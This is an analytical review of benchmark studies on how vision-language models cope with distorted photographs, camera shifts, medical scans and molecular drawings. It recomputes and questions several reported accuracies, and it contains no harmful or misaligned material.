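They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. For comparison, 19 people classified distorted images in a laboratory after seeing each one for 2.5 seconds. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

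| Distortion | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 42.8 | 34.9 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 45.4 | 37.0 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 65.1 | 46.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 80.1 | 84.4 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 54.2 | 60.9 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 36.5 | 38.1 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| All six | 54.1 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

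GPT-4o beat the average person overall, but both models did worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched images. On the last three distortions, both did better than the best person, though people might have done better with more time.

Models may get their high scores on covered images without recognising the object. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of it. Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background, such as water around a boat. Models can't do this with mosaics, because every tile shows irrelevant content and only the overall arrangement of colours helps.

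The distorted images contain enough information for much higher scores, so the low scores on mosaics mostly reflect what the models have learned to do with such images. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on the six distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

### Common objects that are easy to miss

Even undistorted photographs can be difficult for models. *OODBench*, by Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), tests models on common objects that are not the main subject of a photograph or that look unusual, such as a handbag at the edge of a street scene. The images come from two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and LVIS, and two of driving scenes.

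Lin and colleagues found such cases by using CLIP and BLIP-2 to score how well each image matches the name of an object in it. A model flags an item if the score is below 0.05 or the name of another object scores higher. Items that both models flag form the hard set, and items that only one flags form the simple set. The vision-language models then answer two questions per item, one asking whether the image contains the object and one asking whether it does not, so always answering "yes" scores 50%.

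GPT-4o scored 91.95% on ordinary items, 73.37% on the simple set and 65.13% on the hard set. All ten models scored between 58% and 69% on the hard set. InternVL2.5's score fell the most, from 91.66% to 58.49%.

These drops show that the items are hard, but not necessarily that they are out-of-distribution. Lin and colleagues chose items because two image–text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, had trouble with them, and a small or half-hidden object is hard however many similar ones a model has seen. Some of the tested models use a CLIP encoder, so the selection targets those models' particular weaknesses. Replacing these two scoring models with two others changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most 2.2 points, but the replacements work in a similar way.

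Lin and colleagues also estimate that, for 49 of 50 open models, items chosen by the same rules are a negligible part of what the training data cover. Yet *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses COCO photographs as its example of familiar data for LLaVA, because they resemble the model's training images. A photograph can belong to a familiar collection while one object in it gets little attention in the captions. In OODBench, "out-of-distribution" refers to the pairing of image and object, which is a much narrower kind of unfamiliarity than a new style or a new hospital.

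A second test measures how well models can tell whether an object is present, count objects, and judge whether there are more of one object than another. GPT-4o scored 94.8%, 48.3% and 30.8% on these tasks with ordinary items, and 76.4%, 36.0% and 24.4% on the hard set. The fall in percentage points was largest for presence, although Lin and colleagues describe it as largest for comparisons. A comparison earns credit only if the model has counted correctly, and the ratio of the comparison score to the counting score was slightly higher on the hard set (0.68) than on ordinary items (0.64). The difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding and counting the objects rather than in comparing the numbers.

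Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items from 92.0% to 78.1%. Newer models that reason by default may behave differently.

### Objects that the scene suggests

Models also make the opposite mistake and report objects that are not there. A television in a living room suggests a remote control, so a model may answer "yes" when asked about one even if there is none. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) calls such a hint a cue. A cue misleads when it suggests the wrong answer.

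When 18 open models were ranked by their errors on questions about random objects, and again by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.15. A model that does well on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor choice for a task such as building inspection, which requires noticing when a fire extinguisher is missing from its usual place.

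To measure how much a model relies on the scene, Mohammad and Younis edit an object out of a photograph and leave its usual companions in place. They ask the model whether the erased object is present. They also ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image, which controls for damage from the editing and for a general tendency to answer "yes". The difference between the two error rates is the model's reliance on that cue. They then predict its error on a new set of images:

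$$\text{predicted error} = \text{source error} + \sum_j \text{reliance}_j \times \text{shift}_j$$

The source error is the model's error on 200 labelled questions. Shift is the share of questions in the new set on which cue *j* is misleading, as estimated by a separate detector. Suppose model A has a source error of 8% and a reliance of 0.40 on scene context, while model B has a source error of 12% and a reliance of 0.10. If context is misleading on 5% of questions, the predicted errors are 10% for A and 12.5% for B. If it is misleading on half of them, the predicted errors are 28% for A and 17% for B. Model B has the lower predicted error once the share exceeds about 13%.

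Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions in advance, then tested the method on images from two new collections, with misleading context on 80% of the questions. The model with the lowest source error got 30.4% of the questions wrong, and the model selected by the formula got 18.8% wrong. The method didn't help on new COCO images, though they had predicted it would. It also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new setting to calibrate the detector, so it still requires some of the labelling it was designed to avoid.

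A model's reliance on one kind of cue is a poor predictor of its reliance on another. Models that relied on the scene were not generally the ones that relied on misleading text pasted onto the image, a difference that a single robustness score would hide. The study covers 40 open models, many of them small, and doesn't include the leading commercial models among those it tests.

### Photographs from a different camera

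A change of camera can matter even when the scene and the objects stay the same. Gongjie Zhang, Wenhao Li and colleagues, a different team from the CVPR study's, examine tasks that require real distances in *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026). For an object facing the camera, the height *h* of its image is:

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

Here *H* is the object's real height, *Z* is its distance and *f* is the camera's focal length, which increases as the lens zooms in. Doubling both *f* and *Z* leaves *h* unchanged, so a chair 2 metres away looks the same size as an identical chair 4 metres away photographed at twice the focal length. A chair's usual height therefore helps a model estimate distance only if *f* is also available. A model trained on images from one kind of camera can learn to estimate distance as if every image had that camera's focal length.

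The team tested this by resizing images. Shrinking an image to 80% of its size has the same effect on *h* as reducing the focal length to 80%. A model that still assumes the original focal length should estimate a distance of *Z*/0.8, placing a chair that is 4 metres away at 5 metres.

Qwen2.5-VL was trained to draw three-dimensional boxes around objects in ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of real objects found, fell from 45.7 on the original images to 24.3 on images at 80% size and 31.6 at 120%. The predicted positions shifted systematically, which a loss of fine detail alone would not explain.

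More varied training data didn't solve the problem. When the team added training images from five other collections, Qwen2.5-VL's score on the original ScanNet images dropped from 45.7 to 35.4. They attribute the drop to the conflicting focal lengths. But VG-LLM, a model designed for spatial tasks, dropped only from 46.5 to 46.0 with the same images added, so the conflict doesn't affect every model equally.

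Their remedy gives the model information about the camera. For a patch centred at pixel (*u*, *v*), they calculate the direction of its line of sight from the focal lengths and the centre of the image, (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ):

$$\left(\frac{u-c_x}{f_x},\ \frac{v-c_y}{f_y}\right)$$

They add an encoding of each patch's line of sight to its visual vector. They also train on artificially resized and shifted images with matching camera values, and add geometric information from UniDepth v2, a model that estimates depth. On ScanNet images at 120% size, VG-LLM scored 39.1 without these changes, 41.2 with the line-of-sight encoding alone, 42.0 with the resized training images alone and 52.1 with all three.

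When the focal length is unknown, UniDepth, which is part of the team's own system, estimates it from the picture. Photographs must therefore contain some clues to focal length, perhaps in the perspective of walls and floors, and an ordinary vision-language model could in principle learn to use them. This is evidence against the team's claim that the ambiguity cannot be resolved without camera data.

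General-purpose models have made little progress on such tasks. On SPAR-Bench, a test of spatial questions, GPT-5 scored 37.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.3. On a smaller version of the test, GPT-4o scored 36.4 and people scored 67.3. The team's 4-billion-parameter model reached 68.4 after training on data from the same project as the benchmark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so models from 2026 may do better.

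Exposure is another source of camera shift. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the ImageNet-ES tests, which vary the lighting, shutter speed and sensor sensitivity for the same scene. Adapting the model or processing the saved image doesn't fully restore the lost accuracy, because no later step can recover detail that the sensor didn't record. The paper's method therefore adjusts the camera settings to suit the model.

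### A limit on how much a shift can hurt

Blur, unusual scenes and translated questions are hard to compare directly. To compare them, Oh and colleagues propose a common measure based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose four species appear equally often in a set of camera-trap photographs. Each photograph determines the correct name, so the photographs and correct names share log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a model answers "deer" every time, its answers share 0 bits with the photographs.

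Effective mutual information (EMI) is the model's figure minus the figure for the correct answers:

$$\text{EMI}(P) = I(X; \hat{Y}) - I(X; Y)$$

*X* is the image and question, *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *Y* is the correct answer, and *P* is the distribution of the examples. The model that always answers "deer" has an EMI of −2 bits, and a perfect model has 0. The subtraction makes EMI comparable between datasets whose correct answers carry different amounts of information. With 16 equally common species, the correct answers would carry 4 bits.

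EMI cannot detect consistently swapped labels, which matters for the mapping explanation. If a model calls every deer a coyote and every coyote a deer, its answers still distinguish the photographs perfectly, so its EMI is 0. Oh and colleagues prove that EMI approximates a measure of how much a judge would prefer the model's answers, but only for models whose answers are already close to the correct distribution, which excludes this case.

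Their main result limits how far EMI can fall between familiar data *P* and shifted data *Q*:

$$\text{EMI}(P) - \text{EMI}(Q) \le \hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D_{\text{image}}} + \sqrt{D_{\text{text}}}\right) + 8\Delta^{1/4}$$

*D*_image and *D*_text are the Jensen–Shannon divergences between *P* and *Q* for the images and the questions. This divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap. *Ĥ* is the largest value, over all inputs, of the uncertainty in the correct answer under *Q* plus the uncertainty in the model's answer. Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the overall mix of the model's answers and the mix of correct answers, summed over *P* and *Q*. For example, it is large if the model answers "deer" far more often than that is the correct answer.

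The formula assumes that three relationships stay the same: which images accompany a given question, which questions accompany a given image, and which answers are correct for a given image and question. This is more restrictive than it may seem. The overall distribution of images follows from the questions and the images that accompany each one:

$$P(\text{image}) = \sum_{\text{question}} P(\text{image} \mid \text{question})\, P(\text{question})$$

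If neither factor on the right changes, the images can't change either. The assumptions therefore rule out a shift in the images alone, although Oh and colleagues present such a shift as a special case of the result. A second theorem drops the assumptions and adds a term for each relationship that changes, which raises the limit.

The limit can also be too high to be useful. If Δ is only 0.01, the last term is about 2.5, more than the 2 bits that could be lost in the example with four species. And because the limit is only a maximum, a large shift may cause no drop.

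Oh and colleagues tested the simpler formula on four LLaVA models and 61 shifts. For 34 synthetic shifts, they added blur or frost to COCO photographs and introduced typing errors or replaced words in the questions, in various combinations and strengths. For 27 natural shifts, they used more varied photographs at three levels of difficulty and translated the questions into six languages, again in combination. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answer was better than a reference answer.

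EMI tracked these judgements fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.79 for the synthetic shifts and 0.46 to 0.72 for the natural ones. The fall in EMI correlated with the calculated limit at 0.75 for synthetic shifts and 0.57 for natural ones, so the limit accounts for about a third of the variation under natural shifts. Both quantities are estimates, and the assumptions fail when only the images change, so these results support the formula as a rough predictor but don't verify the theorem. The tests also leave out spurious correlations, such as a scene that suggests an absent object.

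## Medical images

Everyday photographs usually show whole objects in colour, large enough to see. Many medical images look almost the same whether the patient is healthy or sick.

### What makes these images unusual

A diagnosis can depend on a very small detail. A chest X-ray covers an area about 43 centimetres across. After MedGemma resizes it to 896 pixels, each pixel covers about half a millimetre, so a lung nodule 6 millimetres wide spans only 12 or 13 pixels. The language model receives each 56 × 56 pixel square as a single vector, and the nodule fills about 4% of that square. Images of microscope slides have far more pixels than X-rays, so researchers usually cut them into patches. In the WILDS version of Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images, a patch counts as cancerous if its central 32 × 32 pixels contain any tumour.

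In some scans, shades of grey also represent specific measurements. A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, on a scale where air is −1,000, water is 0 and dense bone is above 1,000. A standard image file has 256 levels of grey, so if it shows the whole range from −1,000 to 1,000, each level covers about 8 units. Fresh blood in the brain differs from the tissue around it by roughly 30 units, or only about four levels. Radiologists therefore display a narrower range, called a window. With a window from 0 to 80, the same difference covers about 96 levels. Someone has to choose the window before the scan reaches the model, and a window suited to bone can hide a bleed.

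CT and MRI scans are also three-dimensional. A radiologist scrolls through a stack of slices, but most vision-language models receive the slices as separate pictures. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on patient records from a hospital in Johannesburg. The largest record had 1,272 images. They reduced each long scan to 90 frames, which left gaps of up to 10 millimetres, so a small nodule could fall between frames. Even with this reduction, the two Claude models returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of patients, mainly because they accepted at most 100 images per request.

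Images of the same disease vary between hospitals. Pathologists stain tissue to make its cells visible, and the shades of pink and purple depend on the laboratory. Camelyon17 has slides from five Dutch medical centres, so a model has to ignore these differences to do well on it. X-ray machines also leave their own marks on images, so the pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues tested could predict pneumonia from the hospital rather than from signs of disease.

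### Were the models near random?

The CVPR study has five medical datasets:

- Camelyon17 has lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, and the model has to say whether it contains a tumour.
- HAM10000 has 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions in seven categories, including moles and melanoma.
- NIH-Chest has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with findings such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung.
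- XCOVFour has chest X-rays of COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and healthy lungs.
- CT-XCOV has 349 chest CT images from patients with COVID-19 and 387 from patients without it.

The table gives accuracies for the same four models as before. The earlier best scores come from systems built for these tasks.

| Dataset | Chance | Claude 3 | Qwen2-VL | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | Earlier best |
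|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.500 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.472 | 0.485 | 0.948 |
| HAM10000 | 0.143 | 0.288 | 0.185 | 0.487 | 0.571 | 0.965 |
| NIH-Chest | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.294 |
| XCOVFour | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.591 | 0.190 | 0.390 | 0.955 |
| CT-XCOV | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.450 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.930 |

Zhang and colleagues write that all 15 of their models made near-random predictions on all the medical and molecular datasets. That is true of Camelyon17 and CT-XCOV for the 13 models whose medical scores they list. Every score on these two datasets was between 0.443 and 0.588, except for three that probably reflect unusable answers.

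On the X-ray dataset XCOVFour, MiniGPT-4, a small open model, scored 0.633 and Qwen2-VL scored 0.591. Both did much better than they would have by always answering "healthy", the largest category in the full dataset. Healthy lungs account for 1,619 of the 4,431 X-rays that Zhang and colleagues list in the first version of their paper, so always giving that answer would score 0.365 on a sample with the same proportions.

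Gemini's score of 0.571 on HAM10000 is four times the chance level, but its significance depends on the mix of categories in the test sample. Moles make up about 67% of the full dataset, so in a sample with the same proportions, a program that ignored the images and always answered "mole" would score about 0.67, higher than Gemini. If the sample instead had equal numbers of all seven categories, that program would score 0.143, and Gemini must have recognised many of the lesions.

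The main text of the study does not give the proportions for this test, but a later experiment on in-context examples used equal numbers per category. Before receiving any examples, GPT-4 scored 0.544 on HAM10000 and Gemini scored 0.533. These scores may be weak evidence of recognition, because the later experiment probably used fewer categories than the main one. GPT-4 scored 0.634 on NIH-Chest in the later experiment and 0.098 in the main one, a difference that balancing alone can hardly explain, and the researchers describe dividing the categories into two groups. If the models chose between only two kinds of lesion, chance was 0.5 and both scored only slightly above it.

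NIH-Chest has similar problems. The prompt in the first version lists 20 findings, which matches the chance level of 0.050. But an X-ray can show several findings and the model can name only one, so it can lose credit for a correct answer. Software assigned the labels by searching the written reports, which adds further errors. More than half of the X-rays in the full dataset have the label "No Finding", so on a proportional sample, always giving that answer would beat even the earlier best score of 0.294. That score therefore probably comes from a balanced sample or from balanced accuracy. If the models were also tested on a balanced sample, Gemini's 0.134 was weak but clearly better than guessing.

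The evidence supports a narrower claim than the study makes. No model performed nearly as well as the specialised systems, and every model failed on the tumour and COVID-19 CT tasks. Some models may have recognised a fair amount in the skin lesion and chest X-ray images.

### Fifty hard cases without a patient history

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models with doctors. Radiologists from several institutions submitted cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50. Each case was a single image with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach without laboratory results or other tests. The images were not public, and a reverse image search found no copies online.

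Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each had to name the most specific diagnosis. They received no patient history or list of options, so there was almost no text to guess from. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. The researchers ran each model three times in its reasoning mode through its public website. The table shows the average scores in percent.

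| Image type | Cases | Radiologists | Trainees | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 24 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 29 |
| MRI | 13 | 98 | 58 | 45 | 35 |
| X-ray | 13 | 89 | 53 | 31 | 22 |
| All | 50 | 83 | 45 | 30 | 29 |

The other models scored lower, with OpenAI's o3 at 23%, Grok-4 at 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1%. GPT-5 scored higher on MRI than on CT, but there were only 13 MRI cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its MRI score runs from 25% to 67%. The difference therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 reads MRI better than CT.

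The trainees' overall score of 45% is inconsistent with their scores of at least 53% on every type of image. Weighting the three scores by the number of cases gives 56%. The same calculation gives 87% for the radiologists rather than the reported 83%, but it reproduces both models' overall scores. The gap between GPT-5 and the doctors is large either way, but the trainees' score matters for later comparisons.

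More reasoning barely improved GPT-5's score. Run through OpenAI's API, the model scored 25% at low reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, while its average response time rose from 10 seconds to 66. If a model misreads the image at the start, further reasoning based on that misreading may not correct it.

Datta and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning and illustrated each type of error with examples from GPT-5. Some errors were perceptual. In one scan, the lower end of the tube from the left kidney bulged into the bladder. GPT-5 missed this and reported many cysts in two normal kidneys, which led it to diagnose polycystic kidney disease. In another case, it noticed a cyst in the chest but failed to place it in the right atrium of the heart.

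Other errors were in interpretation. GPT-5 identified a raised collarbone, a sign of a dislocation where it meets the shoulder blade, but diagnosed a dislocation of the shoulder joint itself. Given a brain scan showing Joubert syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, it diagnosed a different disease of the brainstem and stopped considering alternatives. It also sometimes contradicted itself, for example by describing a narrow heart and overinflated lungs on a chest X-ray and then calling the X-ray normal.

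The researchers noticed several biases that could contribute to such errors. GPT-5 tended to misdiagnose rare malformations of the lungs and their blood vessels as common conditions such as pneumonia, possibly because those conditions appear often in public datasets. In a patient with liver disease, it focused on an artefact in the spleen and overlooked the shrunken liver. It found both abnormal joins between bones in a patient's foot but named only one in its answer, perhaps because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

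The model described the raised collarbone but gave it the wrong name, which is consistent with a mapping failure. The missed bulge could be due to weak visual features or to features that the language model didn't use. Written reasoning can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains only what the language model produced. Testing the encoder's features requires a probe. Datta and colleagues describe perceptual errors as prevalent but give examples rather than counts.

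### Diagnosing from a case file

Models do much better when they receive a patient's whole file. Bassett and colleagues assembled the records of 539 inpatients, including notes on symptoms and examinations, vital signs, laboratory results, scans and the radiologists' reports on them. Pairs of senior specialists reviewed 300 of these cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. A panel of three language models then scored how well the specialists' diagnoses matched those of the ten models tested and those the ward doctors had recorded.

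All ten models scored higher than the ward doctors on average. GPT-5.1 scored highest, and the ward doctors' diagnosis was better than its diagnosis in at most 18% of cases. The researchers had chosen 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward doctors disagreed, but the models also scored higher on the other 139. The specialists had far more time for each case than ward doctors normally have, and the ward doctors' brief notes may not include everything they considered.

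These results don't show that the models could read the scans. If a file describes a fever, a cough, a high white blood cell count and a radiologist's report of "consolidation in the right lower lobe", a model can diagnose pneumonia from the words alone. Claude Opus 4.1 was the weakest of the ten models but still outscored the ward doctors on the cases it answered. However, it scored 1% on RadLE, where it had only the image.

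Adding the written reports to the scans raised the models' scores by about 6% on average. The gain may have been small because the models had already detected in the scans most of what the reports described, or because the notes and laboratory results were usually enough without either. Comparing scores with and without the scans, leaving out the reports in both cases, would distinguish between these explanations.

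On questions from the Japanese radiology board exam, o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. The model could get most of its score without the images, as with the medical benchmarks in the MIRAGE study.

García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 on 839 questions from Spanish exams for entry to specialist health training. The best score was 94.8%, but accuracy was lower on questions that came with images. The odds of a correct answer on these questions were 0.33 times the odds on other questions when the models received the image, and 0.11 times when they did not. At these ratios, a model that got 95% of the other questions right would get 86% of the image questions right with the image and 68% without it. Receiving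 the image appears to have helped, but accuracy was still lower than on other questions. Part of that gap could be because the image questions were harder in other ways.

### What newer models can do

Accuracy on hard single images has risen quickly. The RadLE team tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases two months after publishing the first results. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report 51% accuracy through the website and an average of 57% over three runs through the API. In one example, a case of an inflamed appendix, GPT-5 had failed to find the appendix and wavered between two other bowel conditions, while Gemini located it, described its swollen wall and ruled out similar diseases.

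The title's claim depends on the trainees' score. Both of Gemini's results are above 45%, but if the trainees really scored 56%, as their results by image type imply, Gemini was roughly level with them. Gemini's improvement over GPT-5's 30% does not depend on the trainees' score.

RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and tests confidence as well as accuracy. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. Each case is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 2,000. A confident correct answer earns full points and a confident wrong answer loses the same number, so a model that answered every case with full confidence and got half of them right would score zero.

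Gemini 3 Pro's raw accuracy was almost as high as the radiologists', according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The gap was larger on the score that includes confidence. The radiologists earned 988.7 points, while the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, earned 758. Open and specialised medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. The Decoder also names GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 among the models. All the named models are older than GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

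Models do much worse on some other tests. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports results on two sets of practice papers for a British radiology exam. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and MedGemma all failed every paper, 70 in one set and 16 in the other. The report comes from the developer of a competing radiology model, and GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning. Pass counts also don't show how close a model came to passing, although all four scored well below the pass mark on the smaller set.

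The type of case may explain part of the difference from RadLE. About half of the X-rays in each of the 70 papers are normal, so a model loses marks if it reports disease in healthy patients. RadLE's cases were chosen for their difficult diagnoses, so RadLE is a weaker test of whether a model can recognise a normal scan.

Finding an abnormality in a complete scan remains especially hard. In *ABRA* (2026), models operate the software that radiologists use to view chest CT and breast MRI scans. Its 655 tasks include pairs that differ only in whether a simulated detector supplies the findings or the model has to work from the pixels. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and the other models handled the software well but scored close to zero at finding new lesions themselves. The paired tasks make this better evidence of a problem with image reading than a low score alone would be.

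Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent model, can examine scans more flexibly. In examples from *HealthAgentBench* (2026), it switches between display windows for lungs and soft tissue, views a scan from several directions and measures suspicious areas. It matched all five reference labels on one chest CT. On another, it matched five of six but missed a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach slides up into the chest. *HealthAgentBench* attributes the miss to a failure to recognise the hernia, since the model opened and displayed the scan without trouble, but notes that the reference label, which came from a written report, might be wrong. The task counts as a failure if the model gets any label wrong, so the pass rate understates how many findings a model gets right.

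Smaller models that anyone can download still have trouble with images. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (November 2026) compared five of them, including Gemma 4 31B and MedGemma 1.5 4B, on three tasks with radiology text and four with images. Gemma, MedGemma and a version of Qwen normally write text, but the test limited them to a single token. The other two are decision models, designed to choose an answer. The smaller decision model, with 3 billion parameters, came close to models with 27 billion on the text tasks but not on the image tasks. None of the three models that write text was best on every task, and each tended to favour certain answer options. This can raise or lower accuracy depending on how common each answer is, as with moles in HAM10000.

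Medical training can narrow the gap for particular tasks. Six radiologists who compared reports without knowing their source ranked those from *ClinFusion* (2026), a medical model, above those from Gemini 3 Flash. But general-purpose assistants still do poorly on hard cases, even outside radiology. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, on 32 unusual patient cases at the level expected of a surgical trainee. The systems passed between 15.6% and 25% of the cases, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Because the cases were unusual, these rates don't describe how the systems would do with ordinary patients.

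Progress on pathology and skin images is harder to judge, because most of these newer tests involve radiology. Gemini 3 Pro can use microscope images, since its accuracy on MicroVQA fell by more than half when Asadi and colleagues withheld them. But a model could do well on that benchmark's multiple-choice questions about biological research without being able to find a tumour in a lymph node. For skin lesions, a new score on HAM10000 would be hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of moles in the sample and whether the model had trained on the same photographs.

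## Molecular drawings and other scientific images

A model given a drawing of a molecule can be asked to read the structure, by identifying the atoms and how they connect, or to predict a property that the drawing doesn't show, such as whether the molecule blocks a particular protein. Prediction of this kind differs from diagnosis from an X-ray, which often shows signs of the disease that the model has to name. All four molecular datasets in the CVPR study test prediction, so low scores on them are weak evidence of how well models read structures.

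### One molecule as a drawing and as text

Chemists also write molecules as text, most often in a notation called SMILES. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and hydrogen atoms usually don't appear. *DrugOOD* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example CC(CCCCCO)O, or heptane-1,6-diol. This molecule is a chain of seven carbon atoms, with one oxygen atom on the last carbon and another on the second carbon from the other end.

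A chemist would draw this molecule as a zigzag line, with a carbon atom at each corner or bare end and each oxygen shown as "OH". The drawing clearly shows that the two oxygens are far apart, with seven bonds between them, but in the SMILES string only a parenthesis separates them. Ji and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes it harder for language models to learn from SMILES.

The string has the advantage of spelling out every carbon, while a reader of the drawing has to count unlabelled corners. Someone who misses a corner can mistake the molecule for hexane-1,5-diol. But a molecule can have many valid strings. OCCCCCC(C)O describes the same molecule starting from the other end, so a scoring program has to convert both strings to a standard form before comparing them.

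A model that misreads a single wedge may also identify the wrong compound. The four neighbours of the second carbon can sit in two arrangements that are mirror images of each other. In a drawing, they are distinguished by a solid or dashed wedge in place of a plain line, and in SMILES by the symbols @ and @@. The two forms can have different properties.

### Predicting whether a molecule is active

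DrugOOD takes its data from ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory measurements on drug-like molecules. The specialist scores that the CVPR study cites come from versions of DrugOOD based on IC50, the concentration of a molecule that halves a protein's activity. Ji and colleagues put the measurements on a logarithmic scale:

$$p = -\log_{10}(\text{IC50 in moles per litre})$$

A molecule with an IC50 of 10 micromoles per litre has a *p* of 5, and one with an IC50 of 1 micromole per litre has a *p* of 6. The threshold for "active" is the median *p* of the dataset if that lies between 4 and 6, and 5 otherwise. In three of the four versions, 83,802 of the 95,236 molecules (88%) are active. The threshold there must be 5, because a median would put about half the molecules on each side.

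The four versions differ in how they separate the training data from the test data:

- In the assay split, the test molecules come from different laboratory experiments.
- In the scaffold split, they have different central frameworks of atoms.
- In the size split, they have fewer atoms than the training molecules.
- In the protein split, the measurements involve different proteins.

These splits are meant for models trained on one part of DrugOOD and tested on another. The vision-language models were not trained this way, so for them the four datasets are little more than four samples of molecules.

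The table compares their accuracies with the results of Ji and colleagues' specialist model, a graph neural network that receives a list of atoms and bonds instead of a drawing. For the protein split, the model also receives the protein's amino-acid sequence. The last column gives its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one.

| Split | Claude 3 | Qwen2-VL | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | Specialist accuracy | Specialist AUROC |
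|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | 0.542 | 0.577 | 0.504 | 0.519 | 0.821 | 0.720 |
| Scaffold | 0.552 | 0.405 | 0.565 | 0.495 | 0.763 | 0.695 |
| Size | 0.490 | 0.433 | 0.475 | 0.491 | 0.714 | 0.675 |
| Protein | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.804 | 0.689 |

Zhang and colleagues use the specialist's accuracy as their benchmark, which makes the gap look larger than it probably is. Ji and colleagues report similar proportions of active molecules in the training and test parts of the assay split, so always answering "active" would score about 0.88 there, more than the specialist's 0.821. The sample in the CVPR study, by contrast, seems to be balanced, since several scores are exactly 0.500.

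AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of active molecules, so it allows a fairer comparison. If the specialist's scores for active and inactive molecules follow bell curves of equal width, its best accuracy on a balanced sample would be:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives accuracies between 0.63 and 0.66 for the four splits. LLaVA, which scored between 0.620 and 0.624 on all four, would then be almost as accurate as the specialist.

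The samples may not have been balanced. CLIP scored between 0.250 and 0.308 on the four datasets, and mPLUG-owl, another open model, scored between 0.230 and 0.306 in the study's first version. Both did worst on the scaffold split and best on the size split. An error only in CLIP's scoring would not explain this pattern. It could arise if both models gave the same single answer for almost every molecule and that answer was right for a quarter to a third of them. In that case, the scores of exactly 0.500 must come from different samples or a different scoring rule.

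LLaVA's score is also weak evidence that it understood the molecules. The first version shows its replies to two drawings. It based both answers on the colour of the bonds, and only one was right. Many drawing programs colour oxygen red and nitrogen blue, so colour may give a slight clue to a molecule's composition even to a model that can't follow its structure.

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 in that round, recognised both images as chemical structures. It got the first molecule wrong with high confidence and the second right with low confidence, citing a lack of information. The low confidence was reasonable if the researchers used the study's standard prompt unchanged, because that prompt didn't name a protein, and a molecule can be active against one protein and inactive against another.

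For the assay, scaffold and size splits, DrugOOD leaves out the protein and averages repeated measurements of the same molecule. In the protein split, each label applies to a molecule paired with a protein, so the same drawing can be labelled "active" in one example and "inactive" in another. A model given only the drawing cannot distinguish them.

Reading the drawing perfectly would not solve the task either. For the assay split, the specialist received the exact structures and trained on 34,179 labelled molecules. Its AUROC was 0.896 on new molecules from familiar experiments but 0.720 on molecules from new experiments. Five training methods designed for such shifts did no better. A vision-language model without this training could read every atom correctly and still score 0.5, which is chance.

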